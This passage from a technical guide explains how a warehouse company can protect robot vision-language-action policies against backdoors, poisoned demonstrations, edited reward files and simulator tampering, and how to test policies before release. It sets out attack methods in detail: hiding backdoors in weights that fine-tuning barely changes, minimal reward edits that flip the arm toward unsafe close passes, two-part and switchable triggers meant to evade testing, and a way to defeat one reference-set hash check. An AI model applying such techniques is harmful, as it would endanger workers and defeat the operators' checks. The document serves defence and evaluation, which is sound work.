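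They then found that fine-tuning changed the parts of the network that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that output actions and take in joint positions. This makes sense, since a new robot or task mostly requires different movements, and the network can go on recognising cups as before. Their attack, INFUSE, exploits this difference. The attacker fine-tunes a clean model on several tasks, measures how much each part changes, and then freezes everything except the parts that hardly changed and plants the backdoor there. When the buyer later trains the model, mainly the other parts change.

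| Setting, after clean fine-tuning | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA in LIBERO (simulated) | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5 in LIBERO (simulated) | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA in SimplerEnv (simulated) | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT on a real arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

How well a backdoor survives fine-tuning appears to depend on which parts of the model it is planted in. After fine-tuning, attack success was 42.2% when Zhou and colleagues planted the same backdoor throughout the OpenVLA model, and 10.8% when they planted it only in the parts that change most. Clean success was 95.0% with INFUSE and 96.4% for a normal model.

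These attack rates measure lost ability. The formula is

attack success = (1 − s_trigger/n_trigger) × (s_clean/n_clean)

where s is the attacked model's task success, n is a normal model's, and the result cannot exceed 100%. In one real task, knocking over an object, the attacked model succeeded in 8% of trials with the trigger (a blue mug) in view and 44% without it. The normal model managed 45% and 46%. That gives (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or 78.6%. Nothing in the formula checks whether the arm did what the attacker wanted.

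The real-arm result is also weaker than the 79.8% figure suggests. Across three tasks, the normal model succeeded in only 29.3% of trials, and the attacked one in 28.3% without the mug and about 5% with it. The attacker also had a good idea of what buyers would do, because Zhou and colleagues chose the stable parts by fine-tuning on real-world recordings and the same groups of simulated tasks they later used for testing. Fine-tuning for an unusual robot might disturb the backdoor more.

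Even so, fine-tuning shouldn't count as a cleaning step. Huang and colleagues also tried it against their own attack, and 5,000 steps of clean training reduced target success only from 86.4% to 73.4%. Clean success fell by five points over the same period, so part of the decline may be a general loss of skill. Resetting 20% of the suspicious parts of the network also did little against INFUSE, leaving attack success at 90.4%. Companies that train only an adapter may be worse off, since they leave the base weights as the publisher supplied them.

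The company's most useful precaution before any training is to choose a publisher that documents how it made the model, record the hash of the exact version it downloads, and refuse unannounced replacements. This protects against someone who later takes over the publisher's account, but not against an original release that was already poisoned. In that case, the company depends on tests for hidden behaviour and on limits that hold whatever the policy does.

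### Protecting the training data

Each contributor needs a separate account that can add new recordings but cannot change old ones or approve its own. This keeps out strangers and limits the damage from a stolen password. Capping each contributor's share of the data offers limited protection, because two poisoned demonstrations among 202 were enough for an attack on a real robot arm, although that attacker also controlled the training.

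Reviewing what contributors send is probably more useful. In the poisoned demonstrations of Huang and colleagues, the arm's actions don't match the instruction, and a person watching the video could see this. TrapVLA's altered demonstrations end in a missed grasp or a misplaced object, so checking that each recorded task succeeded should catch many of them. Neither check would reveal BadVLA, whose recorded actions are correct. Huang and colleagues tested only defences applied after training, so it is unknown how many poisoned demonstrations a tired reviewer would catch among thousands.

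Reading the instructions alone is a poor substitute. Liu and colleagues gave TrapVLA's prompts to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked whether each had been maliciously modified. It labelled all 185 clean, including the 148 that contained a trigger. They also tried ONION, a filter that deletes words that make a sentence less natural. It caught 2.7% of the triggered prompts at its default setting and 56.8% at its most aggressive, where it also altered 94.6% of the clean ones. A list of banned phrases would do little better, because replacing a word in the trigger with a synonym lowered attack success by less than two points.

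After a recording passes review, the company can hash its video, instruction and actions, add the hash to a list, and sign the list. The training program recomputes the hashes and does not start if one differs or if it finds an unlisted file. This prevents training on data altered after approval, for example by a thief with the storage key that Microsoft's training scripts use as a fallback. The mathematics of hashes and signatures is strong evidence that this works, but the check does not detect demonstrations that were already bad when they arrived.

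If the company hashes each recording separately instead of hashing the dataset as one file, it can later remove the recordings of a contributor it no longer trusts and show that it left the rest unchanged.

*Provenance records.* For each recording, the company stores who made it, when, on which robot, and which programs processed it afterwards. Each checkpoint's provenance record then points to the signed dataset list. If the contractor's account turns out to have been stolen in March, the company can use these records to find which policies learned from its recordings and which of the 200 robots run them. Without the records, this might take weeks. They don't prevent poisoning, and the search is only as accurate as the entries, so the training program should write the entries automatically.

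*Give suspect demonstrations less weight.* Pandian and Kshetri (2026), in *dataRLsec*, propose a method for data that has already passed the earlier checks. It starts from a small reference set that the company trusts. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell reference demonstrations from those in the main dataset. Its output d is the estimated probability that a demonstration came from the reference set, and the usual way to turn that into a weight is

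w = d / (1 − d)

with an upper limit so that no single demonstration dominates. A demonstration that could have come from either set has d = 0.5 and a weight of 1. One that looks unlike anything in the reference set might have d = 0.1 and a weight of 0.11. The policy then trains on all the data, with each demonstration's error multiplied by its weight. If all the poisoned demonstrations scored 0.1 and the rest 0.5, a poisoned share of 1% would count for about 0.11%.

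This defence should work best against poisoned demonstrations that look unusual. TrapVLA's demonstrations match genuine ones except for a brief stretch, so they might well keep their full weight. The defence could also reduce the weight of genuine but unusual recordings, such as an arm stopping because someone has reached into the shelf, which the company needs for safety. Pandian and Kshetri claim strong resistance to poisoning but give no measurements of the defence. They show only that poisoning harms a simulated running robot, and they concede that the method could struggle with finely crafted attacks.

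The company needs a trusted reference set, recorded by its own staff while a second person watches and stored where contributors and ordinary training accounts can't write to it. The set has to cover the tasks, lighting and objects of the real warehouse, or the discriminator will mark ordinary work as suspect. If an attacker can write to the set, the weighting will favour the attacker's demonstrations, so the company must check it before every training run.

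Pandian and Kshetri include such a check, but it has two faults that anyone adopting it should fix. As printed, it aborts training when verification succeeds and continues when verification fails, apparently by mistake. The design is also flawed, because if the program finds no stored hash, it computes one from whatever data are present and saves it as the standard. An attacker could therefore pass the check by altering the reference set and deleting the hash file. A missing hash should stop the run, and the program should accept a stored hash only if it has a valid signature made with a key that the training machines do not have.

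## Protecting the reward definition and training code

The warehouse company refines its policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, so the arm's behaviour also depends on a reward file, a short program containing a few numbers. If an attacker edits one of those numbers, training may produce an arm that is very good at a slightly different job. Ordinary tests could miss the change because they mostly measure how skilled the arm is.

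### From a weight of 5 to a weight of 3

Suppose the file scores each pick as

score = 10 − 0.1 × seconds − w × close passes

A close pass means the arm comes within half a metre of a worker, and w is the penalty for each close pass. Training can produce either of two motions. The fast one cuts across the aisle, takes 20 seconds and averages 0.5 close passes per pick. The slow one stays near the shelf, takes 35 seconds and averages 0.02 close passes per pick.

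At w = 5, the slow motion scores 6.40 and the fast one 5.50, so training favours the slow one. At w = 3, the fast motion scores higher, 6.50 to 6.44. The two scores are equal at w = 3.125, where 8 − 0.5w = 6.5 − 0.02w.

Both motions complete every pick, so a test that counts completed picks would score both policies at 100%. Over the fleet's 100,000 picks a day, close passes would rise from about 2,000 to 50,000. The company might welcome the new version because each pick is 15 seconds faster.

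Cruder edits are easier to catch. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) give the example of a rival who changes a self-driving car's reward from +1 to −1. If someone similarly changed the reward for a completed pick from +10 to −10, the arm would probably learn not to finish, and the first test would expose the problem.

### The smallest change that works

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, state the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses a target policy π† and looks for the poisoned reward R̂ that is closest to the original R:

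minimise ‖R̂ − R‖, subject to ρ(π†, R̂) ≥ ρ(π, R̂) + ε for every other policy π

Here ρ is a policy's average reward per step, ‖R̂ − R‖ is the overall size of the change to the reward, and ε is the margin by which the target policy must outperform the alternatives. In the warehouse example, the fast motion leads by 1.5 − 0.48w, so w = 3 gives it a margin of only 0.06. Training is noisy, so it might not settle on a motion with such a small lead. To get a margin of 0.5, the attacker would have to lower w to about 2.08.

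The number of rival policies is astronomical even in small problems, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only those that differ from the target in a single state. For each such rival, which takes action a in state s, it is enough to lower the reward for that action by

χ(s, a) = max(0, (ρ_rival − ρ_target + ε) / μ(s))

where μ(s) is the share of time the rival spends in that state. Changing behaviour in a rare situation can therefore take a larger edit, because the reward there contributes little to the average. With 100 states and two actions, their program found the cheapest attack in under a second. They also prove that a suitable reward exists for any target policy, provided that every policy keeps revisiting every state and nothing limits the size of the change.

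Such limits do matter. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ. The learner still ends up with the correct policy if

Δ < (1 − γ) × gap / 2

where the gap is the smallest difference in long-run value between the best action and the next best in any state. In a simulated corridor with five positions, where each move cost 0.1 and the goal paid 1, this safe limit was just 0.0069. Above 0.132, an attack that follows a fixed rule was certain to work eventually. With changes of up to 0.2, such an attack took about 9,400 steps to impose the target policy. An adaptive attack, which monitors what the learner currently believes and may change rewards by up to 1, took about 30. Attacks also worked at 0.1, below the level at which the theory guarantees success.

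Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action wins by a wide margin. At w = 10, the slow motion would lead by 6.30 to 3.00, and an attacker would have to cut the weight by more than two-thirds to change the outcome. Small edits would then have no effect on which motion wins, but anyone who can write to the file can also make a large edit, so the margin helps only if somebody checks the size of changes. A very heavy penalty may also make the arm freeze whenever a worker is nearby.

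Some tasks may be inherently resistant to reward poisoning. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for tasks in which rewards and movements are linear functions of a set of features. The test checks whether an attacker can make a target policy optimal without changing the rewards for that policy's own actions. If so, the attacker needs to alter rewards less and less as the learner adopts the policy. Otherwise, the attacker has to keep altering rewards, and the total change grows in proportion to the length of training.

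The experiments covered three simulated control tasks, including a two-legged runner that the attacker wanted to run backwards. The attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of the environments that the test classed as vulnerable, and failed in 88% to 93% of those classed as robust. However, the test is applied to a simplified model of the task that a program has to learn first, and two learned models of the same task can get different results. One "robust" result would therefore not be enough to show that the warehouse arm is safe from the attack. The test is also little use against an attacker who does not care how much they alter.

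### Telling harmless edits from harmful ones

Engineers change rewards all the time for good reasons, often to speed up learning. Zhang and colleagues mention a technique that does this without changing the optimal policy, *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. The engineer gives every state a number Φ, the potential, and adds to each step's reward

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

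Over a whole pick, these terms cancel except for the potential at the start and at the end. If Φ is zero at the end, the terms add the same amount to the total reward of every motion from the same starting point, so the ranking of those motions stays the same.

For instance, let Φ be minus the distance in metres between the gripper and the item, with γ = 1 for simplicity. An arm that moves from 1.0 m to 0.4 m away gains 0.6 points, and loses them if it moves back. If the edit rewarded approaching but did not penalize retreating, the arm could gain points by rocking back and forth. A reviewer can therefore ask the engineer to write the new term in the form above, with the same γ that training uses and a Φ that depends only on the state.

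How large an edit looks is a poor guide to its effect:

| Edit to the reward with w = 5 | Fast motion | Slow motion | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.50 | 6.40 | Slow |
| Double every term | 11.00 | 12.80 | Slow |
| Add shaping, starting 1 m from the item | 6.50 | 7.40 | Slow |
| Lower w to 3 | 6.50 | 6.44 | Fast |
| Subtract a further 0.1 per second | 3.50 | 2.90 | Fast |
| Redefine a close pass so that half as many count | 6.75 | 6.45 | Fast |

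The last two edits leave the safety weight w unchanged, so reviewers who check only that weight would miss both. Subtracting 0.1 per second can seem neutral because it applies to every motion, but it doubles the time penalty to 0.2 per second, and the fast motion earns the higher reward once that penalty exceeds 0.16.

Reward shaping preserves the optimal policy, but a real training run stops before reaching it and may produce a different policy after the edit, so the company should retest the policy even after a change that looks harmless.

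### Tampering that leaves the reward file alone

An attacker with access to the training machine can alter rewards in memory without changing the file that defines them. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) uses this kind of access to plant backdoors. After the learner finishes an episode, the attack picks a small share of the steps, adds the trigger to the recorded observations, and rewards the attacker's chosen action while penalising all others. It also adjusts the reward of the step before each altered one, so that the planted rewards do not affect what the policy learns about ordinary situations.

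Earlier attacks added a fixed bonus for taking the attacker's action, but the learner could still choose another action if it earned more reward. Rathbun and colleagues subtract an estimate of the future reward, so the task's rewards no longer outweigh the bonus. They prove that the best policy for the altered problem always takes the attacker's action when the trigger appears and is also the best policy for the original task.

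In six simulated tasks, the poisoned policies chose the attacker's action 100% of the time when the trigger was present, and kept at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned policy's score. In the robot navigation task, two earlier attacks succeeded 86.7% and 70.6% of the time. Scores in that task had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so a developer would not notice a 3.5% drop. Poisoning 0.25% of the observations was enough for over 95% success on a highway-merging task, and as little as 0.001% was enough in the video game Breakout. An attack counts as successful if the policy chooses the attacker's action, which is not necessarily dangerous.

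*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes a backdoor attack that requires no access to the training machine. The attacker publishes a policy, which the victim uses as another participant in the training simulation. This policy can only observe and act, like a harmless one, but its actions ensure that the victim's policy earns more reward when it learns the planted behaviour. A particular sequence of moves later triggers that behaviour. The warehouse company could be exposed if it downloaded a policy to play the workers or other robots in its simulator.

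Tampering with simulator settings can corrupt a policy even when the reward file is correct. For example, if someone doubles a robot arm's braking deceleration in the simulator from the real arm's 5 m/s² to 10 m/s², the simulated arm stops from 1.5 m/s in about 11 cm, while the real one needs about 23 cm. A policy that learned to brake at the last moment will therefore overshoot by about 11 cm. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023) point out in *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* that third parties can often easily access settings such as surface friction.

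Attacks on the simulator's physics are harder to design than attacks on rewards. In Rakhsha and colleagues' smallest example, which has four states, no change to the physics could give the target policy a margin above 0.85, while a change to the rewards always could. This offers only modest reassurance, because a company may review its rewards carefully but barely check its friction values.

Xu and colleagues also propose a way to repair a poisoned policy. Several training systems share what they have learned about how their environments behave, and the affected robot uses this knowledge and a few trials in its real surroundings to correct its policy. In a simulated grid world, two episodes were enough. The method assumes that the server sharing this knowledge is secure.

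*Generated training data.* Some teams replace the simulator with a model that generates video of what would happen next. Liu and colleagues warn that one poisoned model can produce many poisoned training examples and corrupt policies whose developers never handled the original bad data.

None of the reward-poisoning or simulator experiments above involved a physical robot. They show that the methods work on the learning algorithms, but the budgets and success rates may not carry over to a 3-billion-weight policy on a real arm.

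### Learned and machine-written rewards

When the reward is itself a trained model, people label examples of good and bad behaviour and a network learns to score new ones, so a reviewer has no w to inspect. Someone who labels close passes as good can weaken the penalty without editing any code. Zhang and colleagues give Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users quickly taught to make abusive remarks, as a real case of corruption through feedback. If warehouse staff rate the arm's picks, everyone with access to the rating button can influence the reward, so the company should add them to its list of artefacts and writers.

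Developers can also ask a language model to write the reward program. A reviewer can at least read the result, but the model's input may have included documentation or code comments that an outsider could edit, so it is sensible to treat the output like code from an unknown contributor.

For any kind of reward, the company can keep a set of recorded motions that people have ranked by safety, and check that a new reward scores them in the same order. With the two motions above, this check would catch the change to w = 3. It would miss w = 3.2, where the slow motion still scores 0.04 higher, so the check should also require a minimum margin. Training may also produce a motion unlike any in the set, so this check can't replace tests of the finished policy.

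### Review and isolation

Every change to the reward needs approval from a second person, preferably one whose targets do not depend on picking speed. The same rule should cover simulator settings, the definition of a close pass, software versions and the options engineers type when starting a job. Training programs often let these typed options override the settings in the file, so reviewing the file alone can miss changes.

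The company should also require *signed commits*. A commit is a saved change in the version-control system, and its signature shows which key its author used. This makes it harder for an engineer to deny making a change. Someone who steals the key can still sign changes, so the system should refuse any change without a second approval, including changes made by administrators and automated accounts.

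Review does not protect against someone who already has access to the training machine, which is why Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolated training systems. Each job should start on a freshly installed machine, have read-only access to its approved inputs, and write only to its own output folder. It should accept no logins and have no connection to the internet or to other jobs. Microsoft's toolchain lacks that last restriction. Isolation does little against malicious code inside an approved library, but fixing the library's version and hash prevents someone from replacing it unnoticed.

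When the job finishes, the provenance record should contain hashes of the reward program, all the settings actually used, and the checkpoint. A separate service should collect these hashes before anyone signs the record, since a compromised job could report the approved reward's hash while using different numbers. The checkpoint's hash matters because attackers can also act after training. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) demonstrates backdoors inserted after training in reinforcement learning and calls for integrity checks across the supply chain, provenance tracking, and monitoring in operation.

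The most direct protection against the edited weight is a safety metric that is not part of the reward. Separate code, with different people approving its changes, counts close passes from the positions in the simulator, and the company rejects any policy that averages more than, for example, 0.05 per pick. In 100 test picks, the slow motion would produce about two close passes and the fast one about 50. The evaluation code needs its own copy of the half-metre definition, because an edit to a shared definition would distort both the reward and the evaluation. Like any ordinary test, this check can still miss a backdoor.

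### What a second training run can prove

If the company suspects tampering, it can retrain on a clean machine from the reviewed reward, code, data and base model. The new policy can replace the suspect one once it passes the same tests. Whether the company can prove that someone tampered with the old policy depends on how repeatable training is.

Training usually gives slightly different weights each time, even with the same inputs. Graphics cards add many numbers in parallel, and rounding makes the total depend on the order in which they are added. In reinforcement learning, one small difference can change an action, which changes the next observation and what the policy learns from it. Two runs without tampering therefore usually produce checkpoints with different hashes, so a mismatch does not prove tampering.

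Some teams can make training deterministic by fixing the random numbers, hardware, software versions and order of calculation, though this usually slows training. If a clean machine then reproduces the checkpoint bit for bit, that is strong evidence that the checkpoint came from the recorded inputs, unless both machines have the same hidden flaw. A match doesn't show that the inputs were good, because a run with a bad input such as w = 3 would also reproduce exactly.

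If training isn't deterministic, the company can compare behaviour instead. For example, it might train five clean policies and check whether the suspect one has more close passes than any of them. But an untampered policy would have the most close passes of the six by chance one time in six. Reducing that chance to one in 20 takes 19 clean runs, which may be too expensive for a large policy. A very large difference, such as 0.5 close passes against 0.02, would be convincing with far fewer clean runs.

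Repeating the reward calculation is much easier than repeating the training. If the simulator runs on a separate machine and keeps its own log, the company can recompute every reward with the reviewed program and compare it with the value that training used. This should expose the in-memory changes that SleeperNets makes, unless the attacker also controls the log. Spot checks would be inadequate because, at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, a run of 10 million steps contains about 100 poisoned ones, and a random sample of 10,000 steps would most likely contain none.

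## Testing a policy for hidden behaviour before release

After training, the warehouse company has to decide whether to deploy the checkpoint on 200 arms. The obvious test is to let the policy pick goods for a while and count its failures. How much this reveals about a backdoor depends mostly on how often the trigger appears during the test.

### What ordinary trials can show

Suppose the trigger is some chance arrangement that occurs in one pick out of 10,000. The probability of meeting it at least once in n picks is

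P = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

Suppose a hidden behaviour's trigger appears at random in 1 of every 10,000 picks. A test of 1,000 picks then has a 9.5% chance of including the trigger at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 picks, or 60 days of work for one arm. After release, a fleet making about 100,000 picks a day would meet the trigger about ten times a day.

Testers also have to notice when a backdoor is triggered. In 30,000 picks, the trigger would appear about three times. If the policy ordinarily fails 5% of its picks, those three failures would be mixed in with 1,500 ordinary ones. Testers would probably miss a backdoor like TrapVLA's, which imitates everyday clumsiness.

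Even this is too hopeful, because an attacker chooses the trigger and decides when to show it. Two-part triggers are easy to keep hidden during testing. *TMT* (2026), a paper on backdoor detection, includes an attack called DropVLA that makes a robot open its gripper when the instruction contains the word "carefully" and a red dot appears in the camera image. The word alone might turn up in a warehouse every day. If each half of a trigger appeared independently in one pick out of 10,000, the fleet would encounter both together by chance about once in 1,000 days, but the attacker could present them together whenever they liked.

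Ordinary trials are still worth running because they put an upper bound on how often accidental problems occur. If n trials pass without a dangerous movement, the true rate under the same conditions is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 picks without one, the bound is about 0.3%, so a fleet making 100,000 picks a day could still make up to 300 dangerous movements a day.

### Searching for the trigger

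A tester can search for an input that reproduces the planted behaviour instead of waiting for the trigger to appear. Researchers first developed this method, called trigger inversion, for image classifiers. For each label, a program adds a pattern to many ordinary images and adjusts it until the classifier wrongly gives that label to as many of them as possible. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, someone may have planted a trigger for it.

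A robot policy has no list of labels for a tester to check, and the planted behaviour may be a long series of movements that each look normal. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to solve this problem for reinforcement learning. It used simulated ant-like and human-like figures that play two-player games, such as racing to opposite finish lines. In the attack it studied, the backdoored player fails after its opponent makes a certain sequence of moves.

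One method trains a new opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect player's. The opponent moves freely for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, and then stands still for about 50 while the program adds up the suspect's rewards. The wait is needed because the suspect takes time to fail. If the suspect falls over, or its total is far outside the normal range, the program treats the opponent's moves as a trigger and gives the opponent a large reward. The moves the opponent finds may differ from the attacker's and still set off the backdoor.

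The tester needs to run the policy in its simulator and see the rewards, but does not need the weights. Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean players in each setting and classified all of them correctly. A search of 2,500 rounds took about six hours on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card. With only 50 clean players per setting, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. In most of the games, the clean players also used a simpler type of network than the backdoored ones, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

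Whether the search finds a backdoor depends on the situation it starts from. In one test, three random starts were enough to expose every backdoored player, but in the least favourable setting a single start succeeded only 11.6% of the time. At that rate, a tester would need about 25 starts for a 95% chance of finding the backdoor, assuming the starts are independent.

Guo and colleagues also built an attack against their own method. They trained the backdoored player to lose slowly, so that its rewards stayed inside the normal range during the wait. The player escaped detection in all four games. The change also weakened the attack, and the player took 14% to 59% longer to fail.

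For the warehouse, the "opponent" could be a program that places objects and simulated workers around the arm. It should search for failed picks and also, using the separate safety metric, for close passes. The search will probably also find weaknesses that nobody planted, and the company should fix those too. The space to search is far larger than in these games, though, because a VLA receives whole camera images and a sentence, while the players received only about 120 to 400 numbers at each step.

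### What image and language defences achieve on VLAs

In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) applied two trigger-inversion methods, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, to two backdoored VLAs on real robots, along with several methods that clean the camera image. The trigger was a checkerboard covering a tenth of the view, and the planted actions included hitting a teddy bear and colliding with a table. The table gives averages over both models and four tasks, with 30 trials for each combination.

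| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93% | 85% |
| UNICORN | Reconstructs the trigger | 71% | 75% |
| BTI-DBF | Reconstructs the trigger, then fine-tunes the model | 58% | 77% |
| ZIP | Blurs the image and generates it anew | 63% | 66% |
| DeDe | Hides random parts and redraws them | 44% | 79% |
| Bera | Finds suspicious parts and redraws them | 7% | 83% |

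Trigger inversion did badly here, even with a large and conspicuous trigger. Bera, which Li, Fu and colleagues developed themselves, did far better. It compares the network's representation of each image patch with those from successful clean runs. It flags patches that are unusual and also receive strong attention in the network's later layers, and a separate small network redraws them. The VLA needs no retraining, but the defender needs access to its internal representations and attention values. Bera was less effective against a red bottle cap that fitted naturally into the scene, and an attacker would presumably prefer such a trigger. No false-alarm rate is reported for any of these methods, so the best guide to the harm they do is the drop in success on clean runs.

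Defences borrowed from language models have similar problems. Li and colleagues tested several against their own attack, BackdoorVLA, which had an average success rate of 75% on OpenVLA in simulation. Asking the language model DeepSeek-Chat to pick out suspicious instructions lowered the rate only to 55%, even though the trigger phrase was the word "magic" between asterisks. Random changes to the text or the image made no difference. Adding a sentence that told the robot to perform only normal tasks stopped the attack completely, but it also reduced success on normal tasks to zero.

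### Inspecting activations and weights

Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally for a given input. A trigger may leave traces in them even when the resulting movement looks plausible. *TMT* proposes a detector that learns from runs without triggers. One small network learns what the image and instruction normally look like as they enter the VLA's main network. Another learns to predict how each layer changes the activations. The detector raises an alarm if either network finds a large enough deviation.

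*TMT* trained the detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on seven others. With BadVLA, the detector caught every triggered run and wrongly flagged 0.6% of clean runs. With GoBA, it caught 83% and wrongly flagged 8.6%. With DropVLA, it caught 74% and had no false alarms. On a real arm with four tasks, it caught every triggered run, again with no false alarms. Four older detectors, built for image or language models, did poorly on tasks they had not seen. One of them, STRIP, overlays random images on the input and checks whether the output stays unusually constant. That suits a classifier that always gives the attacker's label when triggered, but a planted robot movement can change from one moment to the next.

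False alarms matter a great deal when triggers are rare. At the GoBA rates, 30,000 test picks with three triggers would produce about 2,570 false alarms and two or three correct ones. At the BadVLA rates, the same test would produce about 170 false alarms and three correct ones, and a team could review them all in a few days.

A detector also cannot help testers notice a trigger that never appears in their tests, so the first calculation in this section still applies. *TMT* chooses which layer to monitor only after it has flagged and confirmed a triggered run on a familiar task, and a company may not have such a run before release. The paper describes its comparison with other detectors as post hoc, so its figures may be somewhat optimistic.

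The weights contain the backdoor whether or not anyone shows the trigger, so testers could inspect them instead of waiting for the trigger to appear. This requires access to the full model, and so far there are few known signs to look for. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking for parts that stay unusually static during fine-tuning, since INFUSE hides its backdoor in such parts. But their measurements show that these parts also change very little in clean models, so the check could easily flag every VLA.

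### Comparing with a trusted model

If the company has a policy it trusts, it can run that policy and the new one on the same recorded observations and look for large differences between their actions. At π0's speed of 209 milliseconds per pass, each policy would process 30,000 observations in under two hours.

Finding a trusted policy to compare against is harder. The company's previous version came from the same downloaded base model and may have the same backdoor, in which case the two will agree even when the trigger is present. A version trained before the contractor joined would be a better reference for detecting a backdoor from the contractor's demonstrations, but not one from the base model. Two clean versions also differ wherever one has learned something new, so somebody has to identify the harmless differences. *TMT* assumes that the defender has no clean reference. None of these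 VLA studies measured how often such a comparison catches a backdoor or raises a false alarm.

The comparison is better at catching changes that affect ordinary situations. An edited reward, for example, would cause many more close passes even when no trigger is present.

### Removing a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations weakens some backdoors, but INFUSE survives it. Pruning instead disables the parts of the network that are least active on clean inputs, in the hope that some of them serve only the planted behaviour. It requires access to the weights and usually some retraining to recover lost skill. It should work poorly when the backdoor is in parts that the policy also uses for normal tasks. In the closest test on VLAs, Zhou and colleagues reset up to a fifth of the model's modules and barely weakened INFUSE.

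Removal works much better once the defender has the trigger. *TMT* keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored policy and records its actions in a scene without the trigger. A second copy then learns to take the same actions with or without the trigger. After this, robots completed their proper task in 92% to 96% of runs with the trigger, and success on ordinary inputs changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. Guo and colleagues similarly retrained their players on corrected versions of the episodes they had failed, which took about two hours per player.

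Both methods remove only what the tester has found. A policy can have several triggers, like the ten that MuTRAP planted in one soft prompt, and removing one doesn't show that the others are gone. If the company confirms a backdoor in a downloaded base model, it would do better to discard the model than to repair it.

### A backdoor that can be switched off

Most of these tests assume that the planted behaviour appears whenever its visible trigger does. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents attacks that violate this assumption. The attacker poisons 20% of the demonstrations and does not otherwise interfere with training. In the most elaborate version, the policy misbehaves only if its joint readings match a slightly altered starting pose, the camera image contains a certain noise pattern, and the instruction ends with an activating tag. If a restoring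 tag replaces the activating one, the policy behaves normally even when the pose and the pattern are present. A simpler version uses only the pose and the tags.

A defender who found and tested only one or two of the three conditions would see nothing wrong, because no incomplete combination produced the attacker's action in the tests.

Syeda and Elmahallawy tested both versions on SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million weights, using recordings from two tasks on a low-cost arm. The policy's predicted action matched the attacker's in 63% to 71% of triggered frames, and in none with the restoring tag. They then applied four detectors:

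| Detector | What it checks | Result on the two switchable versions |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | Whether an action is unusual compared with clean ones | Flagged 1% to 18% of triggered inputs |
| STRIP | Whether the output stays constant under overlaid images | Missed both |
| Repetition | Whether the same triggered input produces the attacker's action again | Caught both |
| Action shift | Whether triggered inputs change the overall spread of actions | Caught both |

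Isolation Forest flagged 96% to 98% of triggered inputs for an older backdoor. With its threshold set to flag about 10% of clean actions, it was hardly better than guessing against the new attacks.

All four detectors received triggered inputs to examine, and the repetition test also requires knowing which action the attacker wants. A company testing an unfamiliar policy has neither the inputs nor this knowledge, so even the two successful detectors provide little evidence of what the company could find before release.

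The attack also looks stronger in the paper's abstract than in its details. The "perfect clean-task performance" means that no clean frame produced the attacker's action, but the poisoned policies completed only 83% to 91% of their clean tasks. In the poisoned episodes, the altered starting pose replaced the real joint readings at every step, so an attacker may need access to the robot's sensor data as well as the training set. The demonstration on a physical arm was scripted and did not use a poisoned policy. On the larger OpenVLA, the switchable versions succeeded in only 24% to 50% of frames, and the paper gives contradictory accounts of whether the action-shift test detected them.

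With the altered pose present, three tags that the policy had never seen set off the planted action in 10% to 48% of frames, so testers can find the action without guessing the exact tag. Ordinary phrases such as "attack now" never set it off. After an accident, investigators who rebuild the scene but retype the instruction from memory may get the restoring tag wrong, and the arm may then behave perfectly. They therefore need the exact instruction and joint readings from the log.

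### A release test

The company can run the following test on every new policy. It should test the exact bundle the robots will receive, after export and with its final scaling file. It should also write down the pass marks beforehand, because a team with a deadline will find reasons to excuse a bad result.

The test starts with ordinary trials, for example 30,000 picks in simulation and 1,000 on real arms. The simulated picks give a good chance of finding a problem that occurs once in 10,000 picks, provided that the simulator can reproduce it. Comparing them with the real picks helps show whether the simulator is misleading. A person reviews every collision and close pass, plus a sample of ordinary failures, looking for an object or phrase that recurs.

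The testers next run stress trials for work near people, using padded dummies in place of workers, a reduced speed at first and an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the policy. The dummies stand at different distances, reach into the shelf and appear from behind it. The testers add unfamiliar objects, odd wording and unusual starting poses, separately and together. Fifty of each make 125,000 three-way combinations, so most of this testing has to happen in simulation. The testers also run the automated search for close passes at this stage, with at least 25 random starts.

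The company then runs the new and previous versions through the same scenes and compares completed picks, speed, force and close passes. If the previous version makes 20 close passes in 1,000 picks and the new one makes 50, the company holds the release until someone can explain the increase, even if the new version is faster. If the company has a version from before the latest contributor or base model was added, it runs that version through the same scenes too.

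Finally, the team writes a statement of what remains untested. For the warehouse, the team might write that 1,000 real picks without a collision support a collision rate below 0.3% in similar conditions. It might add that the stress trials covered only the listed objects, phrases and poses, that nobody tested altered joint readings, and that the company had no trusted copy of the base model for comparison. The statement should also include the hash of the tested bundle. Whoever approves the release reads the statement first and decides whether the safeguards outside the policy are enough to cover those gaps.

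## Choosing a file format and signing the policy

Once a policy passes its release test, the warehouse company has to make sure the robots run exactly the files it tested. It does this by signing a list of the files' hashes. It also has to choose the file format carefully, because some model files can run a program on any computer that opens them, including the one that tests the policy.

### How loading a file can run code

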